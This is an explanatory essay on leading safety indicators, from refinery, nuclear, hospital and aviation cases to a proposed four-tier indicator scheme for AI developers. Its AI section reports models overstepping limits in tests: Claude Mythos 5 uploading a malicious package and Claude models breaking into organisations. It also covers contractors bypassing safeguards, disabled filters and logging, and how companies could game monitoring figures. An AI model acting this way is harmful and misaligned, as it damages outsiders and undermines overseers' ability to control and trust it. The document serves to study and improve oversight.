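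Anthropic's delay of one training run probably has little effect on the pace of AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay into its model of AI progress and found that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

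That estimate leaves open how much the delay shows about Anthropic's practice, because six weeks of good security work could be worth a lot even if the technology arrived on almost the same day. Outsiders would need to know what the staff did in those weeks and which protections were stronger in January. The estimate is stronger evidence against the idea that the delay gives the rest of the world much extra time to prepare.

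It is also unclear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, and Amodei's essay contained other news, but investors evidently didn't treat the six-week delay as a heavy loss. The delay could still hurt Anthropic in other ways, for example if a competitor gets ahead.

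Anthropic announced a second measure the same day. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research that improves future models. Lifland estimates that if the company kept to this throughout a period of rapid AI progress, full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

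Critics find this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that the inadequacy of the offer nearly makes him speechless. Amodei himself proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. But the waiting period is more useful for measurement than the training delay, because it is a number that applies to every frontier model. Assessors with access to internal tools could record how many days passed before researchers first used each model. If the figures for five consecutive models were 14, 14, 15, 9 and 4, assessors could see a sign of decay in a measure of work done without having to interpret the company's wording.

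The length of a single delay doesn't show whether a company is becoming more or less patient. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The later six-week delay was less than a quarter as long, but the difference doesn't measure a change in the company's patience, because the first delay postponed a release and the second a training run, and Anthropic had different competitors and knew different things about the risks each time.

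Announced delays also leave out the times a company should have waited and didn't. Suppose a company's staff recommend a delay five times one year, and the company delays four times. The next year its models are more capable, the staff recommend a delay 20 times, and the company delays five times. Outsiders see delays rise from four to five, but only someone with access to the recommendations could know that the company went from following its staff's advice 80% of the time to 25%.

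## How hazardous industries look for early signs of decay

Refineries and nuclear plants have kept internal safety records for decades, including kinds that AI developers rarely share with outsiders. Some still missed serious decay because they measured the wrong thing or because people explained away what they saw.

### Injury rates at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid overflowed through a vent stack and exploded. The blast injured 180 people and killed 15, all of them in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed too close to the unit.

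Eight months before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the refinery's managers told a senior BP executive that its injury rate was the "best ever". According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), BP's leaders had considered intervening further at the site but held back because injury rates had improved. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, concluded that BP had mistaken better injury rates for evidence that its processes were acceptably safe.

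Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Companies improve it with measures such as harnesses and seat belts. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions that come from the plant's materials and equipment and can kill many people at once. Companies improve it by inspecting pipes, repairing alarms and keeping pressure within limits. As Hopkins notes, nobody in the airline industry would judge the safety of flights by how often employees get hurt at work.

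Injury rates mostly reflect personal safety because most injuries come from ordinary accidents. Suppose a refinery has 40 injuries a year from ordinary accidents and two from leaks. If injuries from ordinary accidents halve and those from leaks double, total injuries fall from 42 to 24, so the injury rate improves by 43% even though leaks, the more dangerous problem, have become twice as bad.

BP also had figures on process safety, and they were getting worse. Between 2002 and 2004, the number of times a year material escaped from the refinery's equipment rose from 399 to 607. The share of process safety tasks that staff completed on time fell from 95% to 79%, against a target of 90%. By the end of 2004, staff had completed only a third of the tasks arising from investigations of process safety incidents.

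The refinery's process safety manager said that the completion rate had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. This complicates worries about Goodhart's law. Staff may have completed some tasks only on paper while their bonuses depended on the rate, and the Chemical Safety Board did find a habit of ticking boxes at the site. But staff also put in much less effort after BP removed the incentive.

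The refinery's maintenance spending would also have misled an outsider. It rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004, but a significant part of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, so the rise was partly a sign of decay rather than of greater care.

Many people at the refinery knew it was dangerous. In late 2004, consultants surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112 and found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The site's 2005 business plan warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. But reports to BP's senior executives and board left out the refinery's three major accidents of 2004. The Department of Energy (2007), which summarised the Baker Panel's findings for its own facilities, noted that data about individual refineries was lost when it was combined into totals on its way up the company.

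An investigator told the Oil & Gas Journal, in *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, that OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. A refinery's owner and its regulator could therefore both overlook many leaks if the site had few injuries.

### The four tiers of API Recommended Practice 754

After the explosion, the Chemical Safety Board asked both the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, and the main refinery workers' union to develop common measures of process safety. API published the first version in 2010 as *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries*, also known as Recommended Practice 754. It sorts process safety measures into four tiers and leaves out slips, trips and falls unless they are connected to a release.

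| Tier | Subject | Example | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious releases | A leak causes a fire that costs the company at least $100,000 | Events per 200,000 hours worked |
| 2 | Lesser releases | A leak causes a fire that costs $2,500 to $100,000 | Events per 200,000 hours worked |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Pressure rises until a relief valve opens | Number of openings at one site, for example per month |
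| 4 | Operating discipline and management | Staff inspect safety-critical equipment on schedule | Percentage of inspections due |

A release can also count as Tier 1 or Tier 2 if it injures someone or exceeds a set quantity within an hour. The event rate is calculated per 200,000 working hours, which represents 100 people working for a year. A refinery with 2,000 workers has about 4 million working hours a year, so two Tier 1 events give a rate of 2 ÷ 4,000,000 × 200,000, or 0.1.

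The American Petroleum Institute intends only the first two of its four tiers of safety indicators for public comparison, because only those two have standard definitions. Its *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion* (2012) explains that refineries and chemical plants differ too much for common definitions of the other two. Some only blend liquids, while others run violent reactions at extreme temperatures and pressures, and each needs its own safeguards. A plant with 500 relief valves will probably record more openings than one with ten. A cautious plant that sets tight operating limits will also exceed them more often than a careless plant with loose ones, so it may look worse despite being safer.

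Each site must still track all four tiers and report the results to its employees every year. Workers can therefore see a decline in inspections at their refinery that the public figures wouldn't show.

Events in the first two tiers are rare, which limits their use for tracking safety. *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754* (Gomez, 2012) reported an estimate that a refinery with 2,000 workers would have one or two Tier 1 events a year. At many sites, the data could reliably show only a large change, such as a doubling of the rate. Roughly 80% of US refineries have fewer than 1,000 employees, so most would have even fewer events. If a site averages one event a year and its safety doesn't change, it will have no events in about 37% of years and at least two in about 26%.

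The public can therefore use the tiers to follow the industry but not most individual refineries. Gomez, who was the Board's director of recommendations, wanted standard definitions for some leading indicators so that outsiders could compare sites on more frequent events. On its page for the current (2021) edition of *Recommended Practice 754*, API still describes Tiers 3 and 4 as intended for internal use.

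Even a standard definition can change. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body that publishes matching guidance, says in its *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) that the 2021 revision moved outdoor releases of strong acids and bases from Tier 1 to Tier 2. CCPS warns that this may lower reported event counts without reducing the amount of material released. Changes in hours worked can also distort a rate. If a refinery automates half its work and has as many leaks as before, its leak rate per hour worked doubles.

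A count of events also gives a small fire the same weight as a disaster, so companies must now rate the severity of Tier 1 events. They give each event 1, 3, 9 or 27 points in each category of harm that applies, such as injuries, fire damage and effects on the community. There are five categories, so the worst possible event scores 135. The total measures the harm a company caused better than a count does, but it is worse for finding a trend, because one disaster can outweigh a hundred minor events.

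It is hard to tell whether the new measures made refineries safer. EHS Today described a newspaper investigation that found at least 64 deaths among energy company workers and contractors in the decade before the Texas City explosion and at least 58 in the decade after. The small drop is little sign of progress, but the comparison is a weak test of the standard, which existed for only half of the second decade. The totals also aren't adjusted for hours worked, and they mix personal and process safety, as BP mistakenly did.

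### Hopkins's case against the leading and lagging labels

The four tiers run from the most lagging measures to the most leading, but Hopkins thinks these labels are of little use for process safety. He examined the HSE's guide to process safety indicators and found that its examples cover three different things. For alarms, they would be:

- the share of tests that staff carry out on time
- the share of alarms that fail when staff test them
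- the number of alarms that fail when the plant needs them

Under the guide's formal definition, failures during tests are a leading indicator, but one of its examples counts them as lagging. Hopkins also found the Baker Panel's report inconsistent, because its examples of active monitoring measured only whether staff had done the checks, not what the checks found.

That omission matters because a site can do well on one number and badly on the other. Suppose one refinery tests 95% of its alarms on time and 20% of them fail, while another tests 70% on time and 1% fail. The first refinery is more diligent about testing, but its alarms are much less reliable. A company that tracked only on-time testing could report excellent results while its equipment deteriorated.

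Hopkins argues that an indicator should measure whether a safeguard works, and that the events it counts should be frequent enough to produce a meaningful rate. The right indicator therefore depends on how many sites it covers. A regulator can use deaths to track a whole industry, but a single plant may go years without a death, so its indicator has to be based on something more common, such as leaks. Texas City had hundreds of leaks a year, so its leak count was a good indicator even though each leak was a failure that had already happened.

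API accepted this argument in its 2012 presentation and quoted Hopkins's conclusion that the label is "ultimately of little consequence". The label matters less than whether the measure tracks the right hazard, as BP's injury rate shows. A company that wants to act before anyone gets hurt still needs early warning, but frequent minor failures can provide that warning however they are labelled.

Some of the most important warnings are single events that can't be usefully tracked as a rate. Before the explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, equipment there became very cold in an unusual incident that Hopkins thinks the company should have treated as a warning. No one would have kept a monthly count of such incidents, so a company that watches only its indicators can miss an event that should stop work.

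### Nuclear performance indicators and Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has based its oversight of reactors partly on public performance indicators since 2000. Every quarter, plants report figures on things such as emergency shutdowns, backup safety systems and leaks of cooling water. Each figure falls into a green, white, yellow or red band. The NRC needs to do only its normal inspections when results are green, and it steps up its oversight as they get worse.

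The NRC rates reactors on the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, which is a little under ten months of continuous running. Up to three is green, more than three is white, more than six is yellow and more than 25 is red. The NRC uses the same colours for problems its inspectors find, and a red finding indicates high safety significance, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

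Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, had green performance indicators before March 2002, when workers discovered a cavity in the steel lid of its reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack in one of the nozzles that pass through the lid, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel liner was left to hold back the pressurized cooling water, which it was not designed to do. If the liner had burst, the reactor would have started losing that water.

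Most of the indicators did not measure the condition of the lid. A plant can avoid emergency shutdowns and keep its backup pumps ready while acid eats away at the steel. One indicator did track leaks, but only from sources the plant had already identified, so it excluded any leak from an undiscovered crack.

Better accounting might not have been enough, because the leak could have been too small to measure. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes tests showing that leaking boric acid could corrode steel by about four inches a year, even when the leak was too slow for plants' detection systems to measure directly. At that rate, acid would eat through a 6.63-inch lid in about 20 months. Davis-Besse's previous refuelling outage, when workers could reach the lid, was in April 2000, 22 months before the shutdown that led to the discovery.

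There had been other warnings. The industry and the NRC had considered this kind of corrosion in 1993 and judged it unlikely, because they expected operators to find leaks before much damage occurred. By the end of November 2001, operators had found cracked nozzles at every other US reactor from the same manufacturer. The NRC had recommended inspections by December 31, but Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until the plant refuelled in the spring, and the NRC let it run until February 16. Boric acid had also corroded other parts at Davis-Besse at least twice before, faster than staff expected.

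The task force concluded that the plant could have prevented the damage. It blamed the NRC, the plant and the industry for not learning enough from earlier leaks. It also blamed the plant for paying too little attention to safety problems, and the NRC for not putting together what it already knew. Each green indicator meant only that one number was within its limit, but it was easy to take a row of them as a sign that the whole plant was safe, much as BP's executives had done with the injury rate.

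Colour bands also hide changes within a band. A plant could go from no emergency shutdowns one year to three the next and stay green. The thresholds help a regulator decide where to send more inspectors, but someone looking for early decay needs the underlying numbers.

### Drift and the normalization of deviance

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed an explanation for why organisations become less safe without anyone deciding that they should. He described work as taking place within three boundaries. The organisation loses too much money if it crosses the first, staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third.

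Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, financial failure, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs to stay away from the second, excessive workload. Both pressures tend to push the organisation towards the third boundary, beyond which work is unsafe. People get quick, regular feedback about the first two because losses appear in the accounts and tired staff complain, but they may not find out where the third is until they cross it.

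Texas City fits this account well. BP's refining leaders called for a 25% budget cut for 2005, and the refinery's manager was able to reverse only part of it. In July 2004, the refinery's managers had said they would rely more on people and less on new equipment to meet safety and environmental rules. They acknowledged that staff would have to work within a "shrinking margin for human error". Each cut clearly helped the budget, but nobody could see exactly how much closer it brought the refinery to an explosion.

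Multiple safeguards make decay harder to notice. Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 times, and a dangerous situation arises 100 times a year. All three fail together once in a million times, or about once in 10,000 years. If two of them decay until they fail once in ten times, an accident becomes a hundred times more likely, but still happens only about once in 100 years on average. The plant has about a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident, and its managers could easily conclude that the cuts that weakened the safeguards did no harm.

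In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how people can stop seeing a warning as a warning. The book studies the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. On earlier shuttle flights, engineers had found that hot gas was damaging rubber seals in the booster rockets, and the design did not allow for any such damage. Each safe return made engineers and managers more willing to regard some damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and emphasised that those involved mostly followed the rules and believed they were acting responsibly.

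The start-ups at Texas City followed a similar pattern. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and stayed there for over an hour in nearly half. Operators didn't report this, and managers didn't look it up in the refinery's computer records. On the day of the explosion, the tower was overfilled in much the same way, but more seriously. Eight earlier incidents had also involved the vent system, and BP had investigated only two of them as safety incidents.

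Normalization can therefore make an indicator improve as safety decays. If staff report only what they consider abnormal, they will report a problem less often as they get used to it. At Texas City, a count of reported high levels would have been zero, although the computer history showed high levels during most start-ups. Comparing operations with the original design limits avoids this, as long as nobody has quietly relaxed those limits.

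Both accounts are easier to apply after an accident than before one. Every organisation cuts costs and adapts its procedures, and most of these changes don't lead to disaster. Some make work safer, because the original procedure was poor. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who served on the Baker Panel, writes in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry* (2013) that major accidents always have warning signs, but people may not recognise them at the time.

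A sign that came before every accident can still be a poor predictor. Suppose 1,000 refineries operate for a year and 200 have long repair backlogs. Major accidents occur at five refineries, all with backlogs. An investigator who studied only the accidents would find a backlog every time, yet 195 of the 200 refineries with backlogs had no accident. Inspectors could still use backlogs to decide where to look first, because all the accidents occurred in a fifth of the refineries.

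### High-reliability organizations

Another group of researchers began with success. In the 1980s Karlene Roberts and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, where small mistakes could kill many people but rarely did. Organisations like these, which run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents, became known as high-reliability organizations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, building on this work in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), described five traits that they share:

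- **Preoccupation with failure.** Staff treat small errors as possible signs of a larger problem.
- **Reluctance to simplify.** They don't settle for the first convenient explanation.
- **Sensitivity to operations.** Managers know what is happening in the daily work, not just what the plan says.
- **Commitment to resilience.** Staff prepare to contain errors that they failed to prevent.
- **Deference to expertise.** In an emergency, decisions go to whoever knows most, whatever their rank.

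These traits are almost the opposite of drift and normalization. An organisation with the first trait would have investigated the tower's high liquid level after one start-up instead of getting used to it.

BP's own staff used these ideas before the explosion. After a furnace pipe burst in March 2004 and caused a $30 million fire, managers at Texas City used high-reliability theory to analyse the accident. They concluded that "bad news is not encouraged" and that incentives at the refinery might lead people to hide mistakes. That August, the process safety manager told the refinery's managers that people can become complacent when accidents are rare. Staff had described the problem accurately a year before the explosion, but BP responded mainly by enforcing rules for individual workers.

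These traits are hard to track over time. An assessor can count overdue inspections but has no obvious way to measure reluctance to simplify. Assessors can survey staff about whether managers welcome bad news, though people who fear punishment may also distrust the survey. A company that knows the theory can easily learn to talk about its preoccupation with failure, so its language may change faster than its behaviour.

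Researchers often found the traits by choosing organisations with good records and looking for what they had in common. But some ordinary organisations also have good records by luck. If 200 plants each have a 2% chance of a serious accident every year, about 134 of them will have none in 20 years (0.98²⁰ is about 0.67). To show that the traits prevent accidents, researchers would need to measure the traits in many organisations and then see which ones had accidents.

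A clean record can also hide close calls. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found a series of dangerous near misses in the US military's handling of nuclear weapons, which had looked highly reliable because there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental war. Some of the near misses had received little serious investigation because the organisations involved had reasons to protect their reputations.

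### Tests of indicators and safety surveys

Texas City's leak count rose and its completion rate fell before the explosion, but one refinery's record isn't enough to show that such measures predict accidents. Researchers would need the same figures from many sites, including sites that had no accident. In 2012 Gomez listed changes that the Chemical Safety Board wanted in API's standard, including tests of how well different indicators predict accidents. A CCPS workshop, *Process Safety Metrics*, teaches companies to test their own Tier 3 and 4 indicators for "leading value". This advice implies that companies can't assume a measure gives useful warning just because it is labelled leading.

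Surveys of safety climate, which ask employees how much priority their managers and colleagues give to safety, have had more testing. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), by Beus, Payne and colleagues, combined the results of many such studies. The correlation between an organisation's safety climate and later injuries was about −0.24, so a better climate went with somewhat fewer injuries. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in climate accounted for only around 6% of the variation in injuries.

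Injuries predicted later survey answers (about −0.29) slightly better than the answers predicted later injuries, probably because people think less of their employer's safety after someone gets hurt. A falling score may therefore be partly a lagging indicator. These studies also measured injuries, which mostly concern personal safety, so even a strong result would not show that surveys can predict explosions.

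Morrow, Koves and Barnes came closer to addressing major accidents in a 2014 study of safety culture at 63 US nuclear plants. They compared employees' survey answers with measures of plant performance, including emergency shutdowns. Plants with better answers tended to perform better on several measures in the same year, but the correlations with the following year's performance were weaker. With 63 plants, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so a study of this size can easily miss a weak but real relationship.

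It matters whose answers a safety survey counts. At Texas City, the workers closest to the equipment were the most afraid. *Relationship of Safety Climate and Safety Performance in Hospitals* (Singer, Lin and colleagues, 2009) compared safety climate with harm to patients at 91 US hospitals. Hospitals where frontline staff reported a better safety climate had fewer of the complications that good care can often prevent, but senior managers' answers had no such relationship. The study compared hospitals over the same period, so it can't show that a better climate caused the better results, but it is a good reason not to rely on managers' opinions alone.

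Surveys therefore seem useful for finding where to investigate, but too weak to forecast how likely an accident is. A drop in one site's score, especially among frontline staff, would justify a visit from inspectors.

### Near-miss reports in hospitals and aviation

An increase in reported near misses can mean that a site is becoming more dangerous or that its staff are becoming more willing to report them. Based on experience, CCPS advises companies that more reports are a good sign at first, because people are paying closer attention. But it also treats a large or growing number of near misses as a warning of something worse.

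For *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied drug errors on eight hospital units. Detected errors per day of patient care varied about tenfold between units. The units with better leadership and working relationships had higher recorded rates, although Edmondson had expected better-run teams to make fewer errors. The most likely explanation was that nurses there were more willing to discuss their mistakes. However, eight units is a very small sample, and the study could not establish how many errors each unit actually made.

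A much larger study supports part of this explanation. In 2009 Hutchinson and colleagues compared incident reports from acute hospitals in England with other information about the same hospitals. Hospitals with higher reporting rates tended to have better ratings for managing risk and staff who viewed their hospital's safety and reporting culture more favourably. But reporting rates had no clear relationship with death rates adjusted for the kinds of patients each hospital treated.

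Death rates are a blunt measure of safety, because most hospital deaths have nothing to do with unsafe care. The lack of a relationship between death rates and reporting therefore doesn't prove that reporting is useless, but it does mean that a hospital can't cite a rise in reports as proof that its patients are safer.

The main US system for collecting reports of aviation near misses protects the people who file them. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 and removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person files a report within ten days. BP's refinery also had reporting systems, but its 2005 plan warned that staff were not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences". The number of reports would mean very different things in the two kinds of system, because fear of punishment can keep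 the count low even when incidents are common.

Whether reports lead to improvement depends on what people do with them. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley tracked individual US airlines from 1990 to 2007, which helps to separate learning from lasting differences between airlines. Airlines had fewer accidents after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without a clear warning. This fits Vaughan's account, since people can take a lucky escape as evidence that the system works.

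Comparing staff reports with a record that doesn't depend on them can help show whether a rise in reports comes from more openness or more danger. Suppose instruments at a refinery record 50 dangerous rises in pressure one year and staff report ten of them. The next year the instruments record 40 and staff report 30. Reports have tripled, but dangerous rises have fallen by a fifth, and the share that staff report has risen from 20% to 75%. Texas City could have made this comparison for its tower, because the computer had recorded the high levels that operators never reported.

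## Leading indicators for an AI developer

An AI developer could keep four tiers of indicators, much as refineries do. The set below is illustrative, and no company uses it as a standard. Most of the examples come from Anthropic, which has published unusually detailed accounts of its own failures.

| Tier | What it measures | Unit | Who holds the data | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
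| 1. Harm to outsiders | Harm to people, property or other people's computers | Events per million agent tasks | The company and the victims | Deny that its model caused the harm |
| 2. Contained breaches | A person or model gets past a safeguard, but the company stops it before serious harm | Events per million agent tasks, and time to containment | The company, sometimes a contractor | Record the breach as a minor fault |
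| 3. Faulty safeguards | Safeguards that are off and test environments with the wrong settings, even if nobody exploits them | Share of inspected items with a fault, and days each fault lasted | The company, its vendors and testing partners | Inspect less, or only where faults are unlikely |
| 4. Safety work | Overdue safety actions, and evaluations finished before internal use | Percentage | The company | Extend deadlines or shorten evaluations |

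Tier 1 would include the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to a public repository during a test. Anthropic has said it is more concerned by this model's misalignment than by the misalignment in its other test incidents. Victims can check a company's tier 1 count only if they know they are victims, and two of the organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed.

In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover a tier 2 breach. Contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a company's models, and were using the models for things outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors' route had been open for several weeks. Reporting only the 90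 minutes would make a company seem very quick, although the several weeks are better evidence about its monitoring.

Anthropic's longest known tier 3 fault lasted eleven months. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons requests didn't run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic searched these with a Claude model, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

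A simple count would record this as one fault. Ten other filters that each failed for a day would count as ten faults, although they would add up to only ten days without protection, compared with about 335 here. Tier 3 therefore needs to include how long each fault lasted, and preferably how much traffic it affected.

Tier 4 is the easiest to manipulate because only the company holds the data. Suppose 20 safety actions are due in a quarter and staff finish 12, or 60%. If managers move the deadlines for six of the eight unfinished actions into the next quarter, the rate becomes 12 out of 14, or 86%. An auditor could prevent this by calculating the rate from the original deadlines.

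The evaluation measure depends on which evaluations count. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has an unreleased model, called Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and hasn't been through the full set of pre-release tests. Anthropic has no plans to release it. Model 2 would fail a rule that required the full set before internal use, but it might pass one that required a shorter set for internal models.

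### Faults that nobody notices

In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a former ExxonMobil engineer distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. Operators notice an evident failure during normal work, as a driver notices a flat tyre. They may not notice a hidden failure, such as a flat spare tyre, until they need the failed part.

The setting that turned off Anthropic's filters also turned off the logging, so no flagged traffic from these platforms reached reviewers. Any indicator based on those logs would have shown nothing wrong for eleven months. After discovering the fault, Anthropic thought it was more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about.

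One remedy is to insert controlled faults into realistic work and see whether the organisation detects them, limits the damage and recovers, as *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) proposes. Planted faults can also help correct a tier 3 count for faults that the checks miss. Suppose inspectors plant 20 harmless faults, and the company's routine checks find 12 of them along with nine real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the checks catch 60% of real faults, so there are about 15 in total (9 ÷ 0.6). The next quarter, the checks find 16 of the 20 planted faults and 12 real ones. The count of real faults has risen by a third, but the estimated total is still 15 (12 ÷ 0.8).

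The estimate is too low if real faults are harder to find than planted ones. The people who run the checks also must not know when to expect a planted fault, or they will search harder that week.

### Key risk indicators and key control indicators

The most developed proposal for AI companies is *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) from SaferAI, which has also scored the companies' safety frameworks. Under it, developers would first set a risk tolerance, a level of risk they commit not to exceed, and then choose two kinds of measure. Key risk indicators are proxies for the danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking ability, and key control indicators are proxies for how well the safeguards work, such as the number of jailbroken interactions per month.

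Each danger threshold is paired with a safeguard threshold. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a hacking benchmark needs a certain level of security to keep the chance of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, danger and safeguards) determine the third. If a developer can't reach the required level of safeguards, it has to stop development until it can.

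These pairs would give the four tiers a standard that rises with the danger, which they currently lack. Suppose a developer must monitor 90% of its agents' work for one model and 99% for a more capable successor. If it monitors 92% and then 95%, its coverage has improved but no longer meets the requirement.

Choosing the numbers is difficult because, as Campos and colleagues acknowledge, it remains hard to connect a test score to a probability of harm. They would use risk models, which break the path to harm into steps, and ask experts to estimate each step. Aviation regulators have a firmer basis for their limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, because they have long records of how aircraft fail.

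Some companies could begin with figures they already produce. Stelling and colleagues gave one company's framework a score of 6% for its control indicators, even though the company scores each risk out of 64 before and after safeguards. They point out that the company could set a maximum for the score after safeguards.

Kasneci and Kasneci suggest a wider range of indicators, mostly for organisations that use AI systems. The indicators include unauthorised attempts to use tools per 1,000 tool calls, the average time to detect an error, the rate of near-miss reports, and how often human reviewers overrule a system. Kasneci and Kasneci want auditors to follow deployed systems over time and organisations to use near misses to update their tests and controls. They describe the indicators as illustrative. Some are ambiguous. If reviewers approve almost everything, for example, the system may be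 very good or the reviewers may have stopped checking.

Developers of autonomous vehicles already have such a standard, UL 4600. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that it requires indicators that reveal possible violations of the claims in a vehicle's safety case. An AI company could set indicators for a claim such as "our filters cover all contractor traffic". But this method can miss a danger that the safety case leaves out. In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic didn't consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so it made no claim about them for an indicator to test.

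### Figures that developers publish

No frontier developer appears to publish a regular series for tiers 2, 3 or 4. Some have published one-off figures that could start one. For example, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its coding agents' internal work sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, and no real conversation triggered the highest level.

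Many of the 1,000 alerts came from deliberate red-teaming, so the total could double only because staff ran more tests. A second figure would be hard to compare with this one unless OpenAI separated out its own tests. OpenAI also found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported independently. This is a useful check, but it can't reveal problems that both missed.

Anthropic disclosed that it searched 141,006 test runs for break-ins, but Rep. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that the company hadn't fully answered a question about which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered. Anthropic could presumably answer this from its own records. Without the answer, nobody outside the company can calculate a comparable rate for a different year.

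Anthropic could also regularly publish the percentage of internal use that it monitors. The technology blog rud.is (2026) noted that, according to the company's August risk report, after-the-fact monitoring didn't yet cover all employees or all use on sensitive computing clusters. Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to most other forms of internal use of its frontier agents. This is an improvement, but "most" could mean 55% or 95%, and if the next report uses the same word, readers won't know whether coverage has grown.

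Published figures also need outside checks. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. Anthropic also now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low", rather than the "very low" it gave in the report. Anyone plotting these ratings would need to record both the original and the corrected value, or a correction could look like a change in risk.

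### Arguments that the practice transfers

AI developers have reason to borrow from high-reliability organizations because people build and run AI systems. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) argues that in high-risk uses the people and the AI system must together work as a high-reliability organization. Such organizations treat an absence of failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. A developer with this attitude would respond to a tier 3 count of zero by checking whether its inspections are thorough enough.

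Dietterich also concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation can't be highly reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 wanted people, but they also got 2,451 false alarms, which was 91% of all alarms. Officers could still use the system safely if they had time to check each alarm, but not if they were facing someone who might be armed. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what people can do about the alarms.

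His third lesson is that AI systems should watch the organisation for complacency and overconfidence, and have the power to halt operations. Anthropic tried a mild version of this in August 2026, when it gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked whether the draft risk report was faithful to them. The model judged the report largely faithful but criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic published the criticism. A reviewer like this can read far more than a person can but, as Mythos 5 pointed out, it has a conflict of interest when the report is about models like itself.

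Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's theory to AI companies. They identify four causes of drift:

- pressure to release products
- false confidence from earlier successes
- organisational divisions that keep warnings from the people who could act on them
- oversight that gradually loses its independence

They argue that AI companies face all four at once, with less experience than earlier organisations had. When Boeing certified the 737 MAX, it had five decades of experience with the 737, and its own employees did much of the safety work that the regulator nominally oversaw. AI companies write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety policies, for systems they understand less well.

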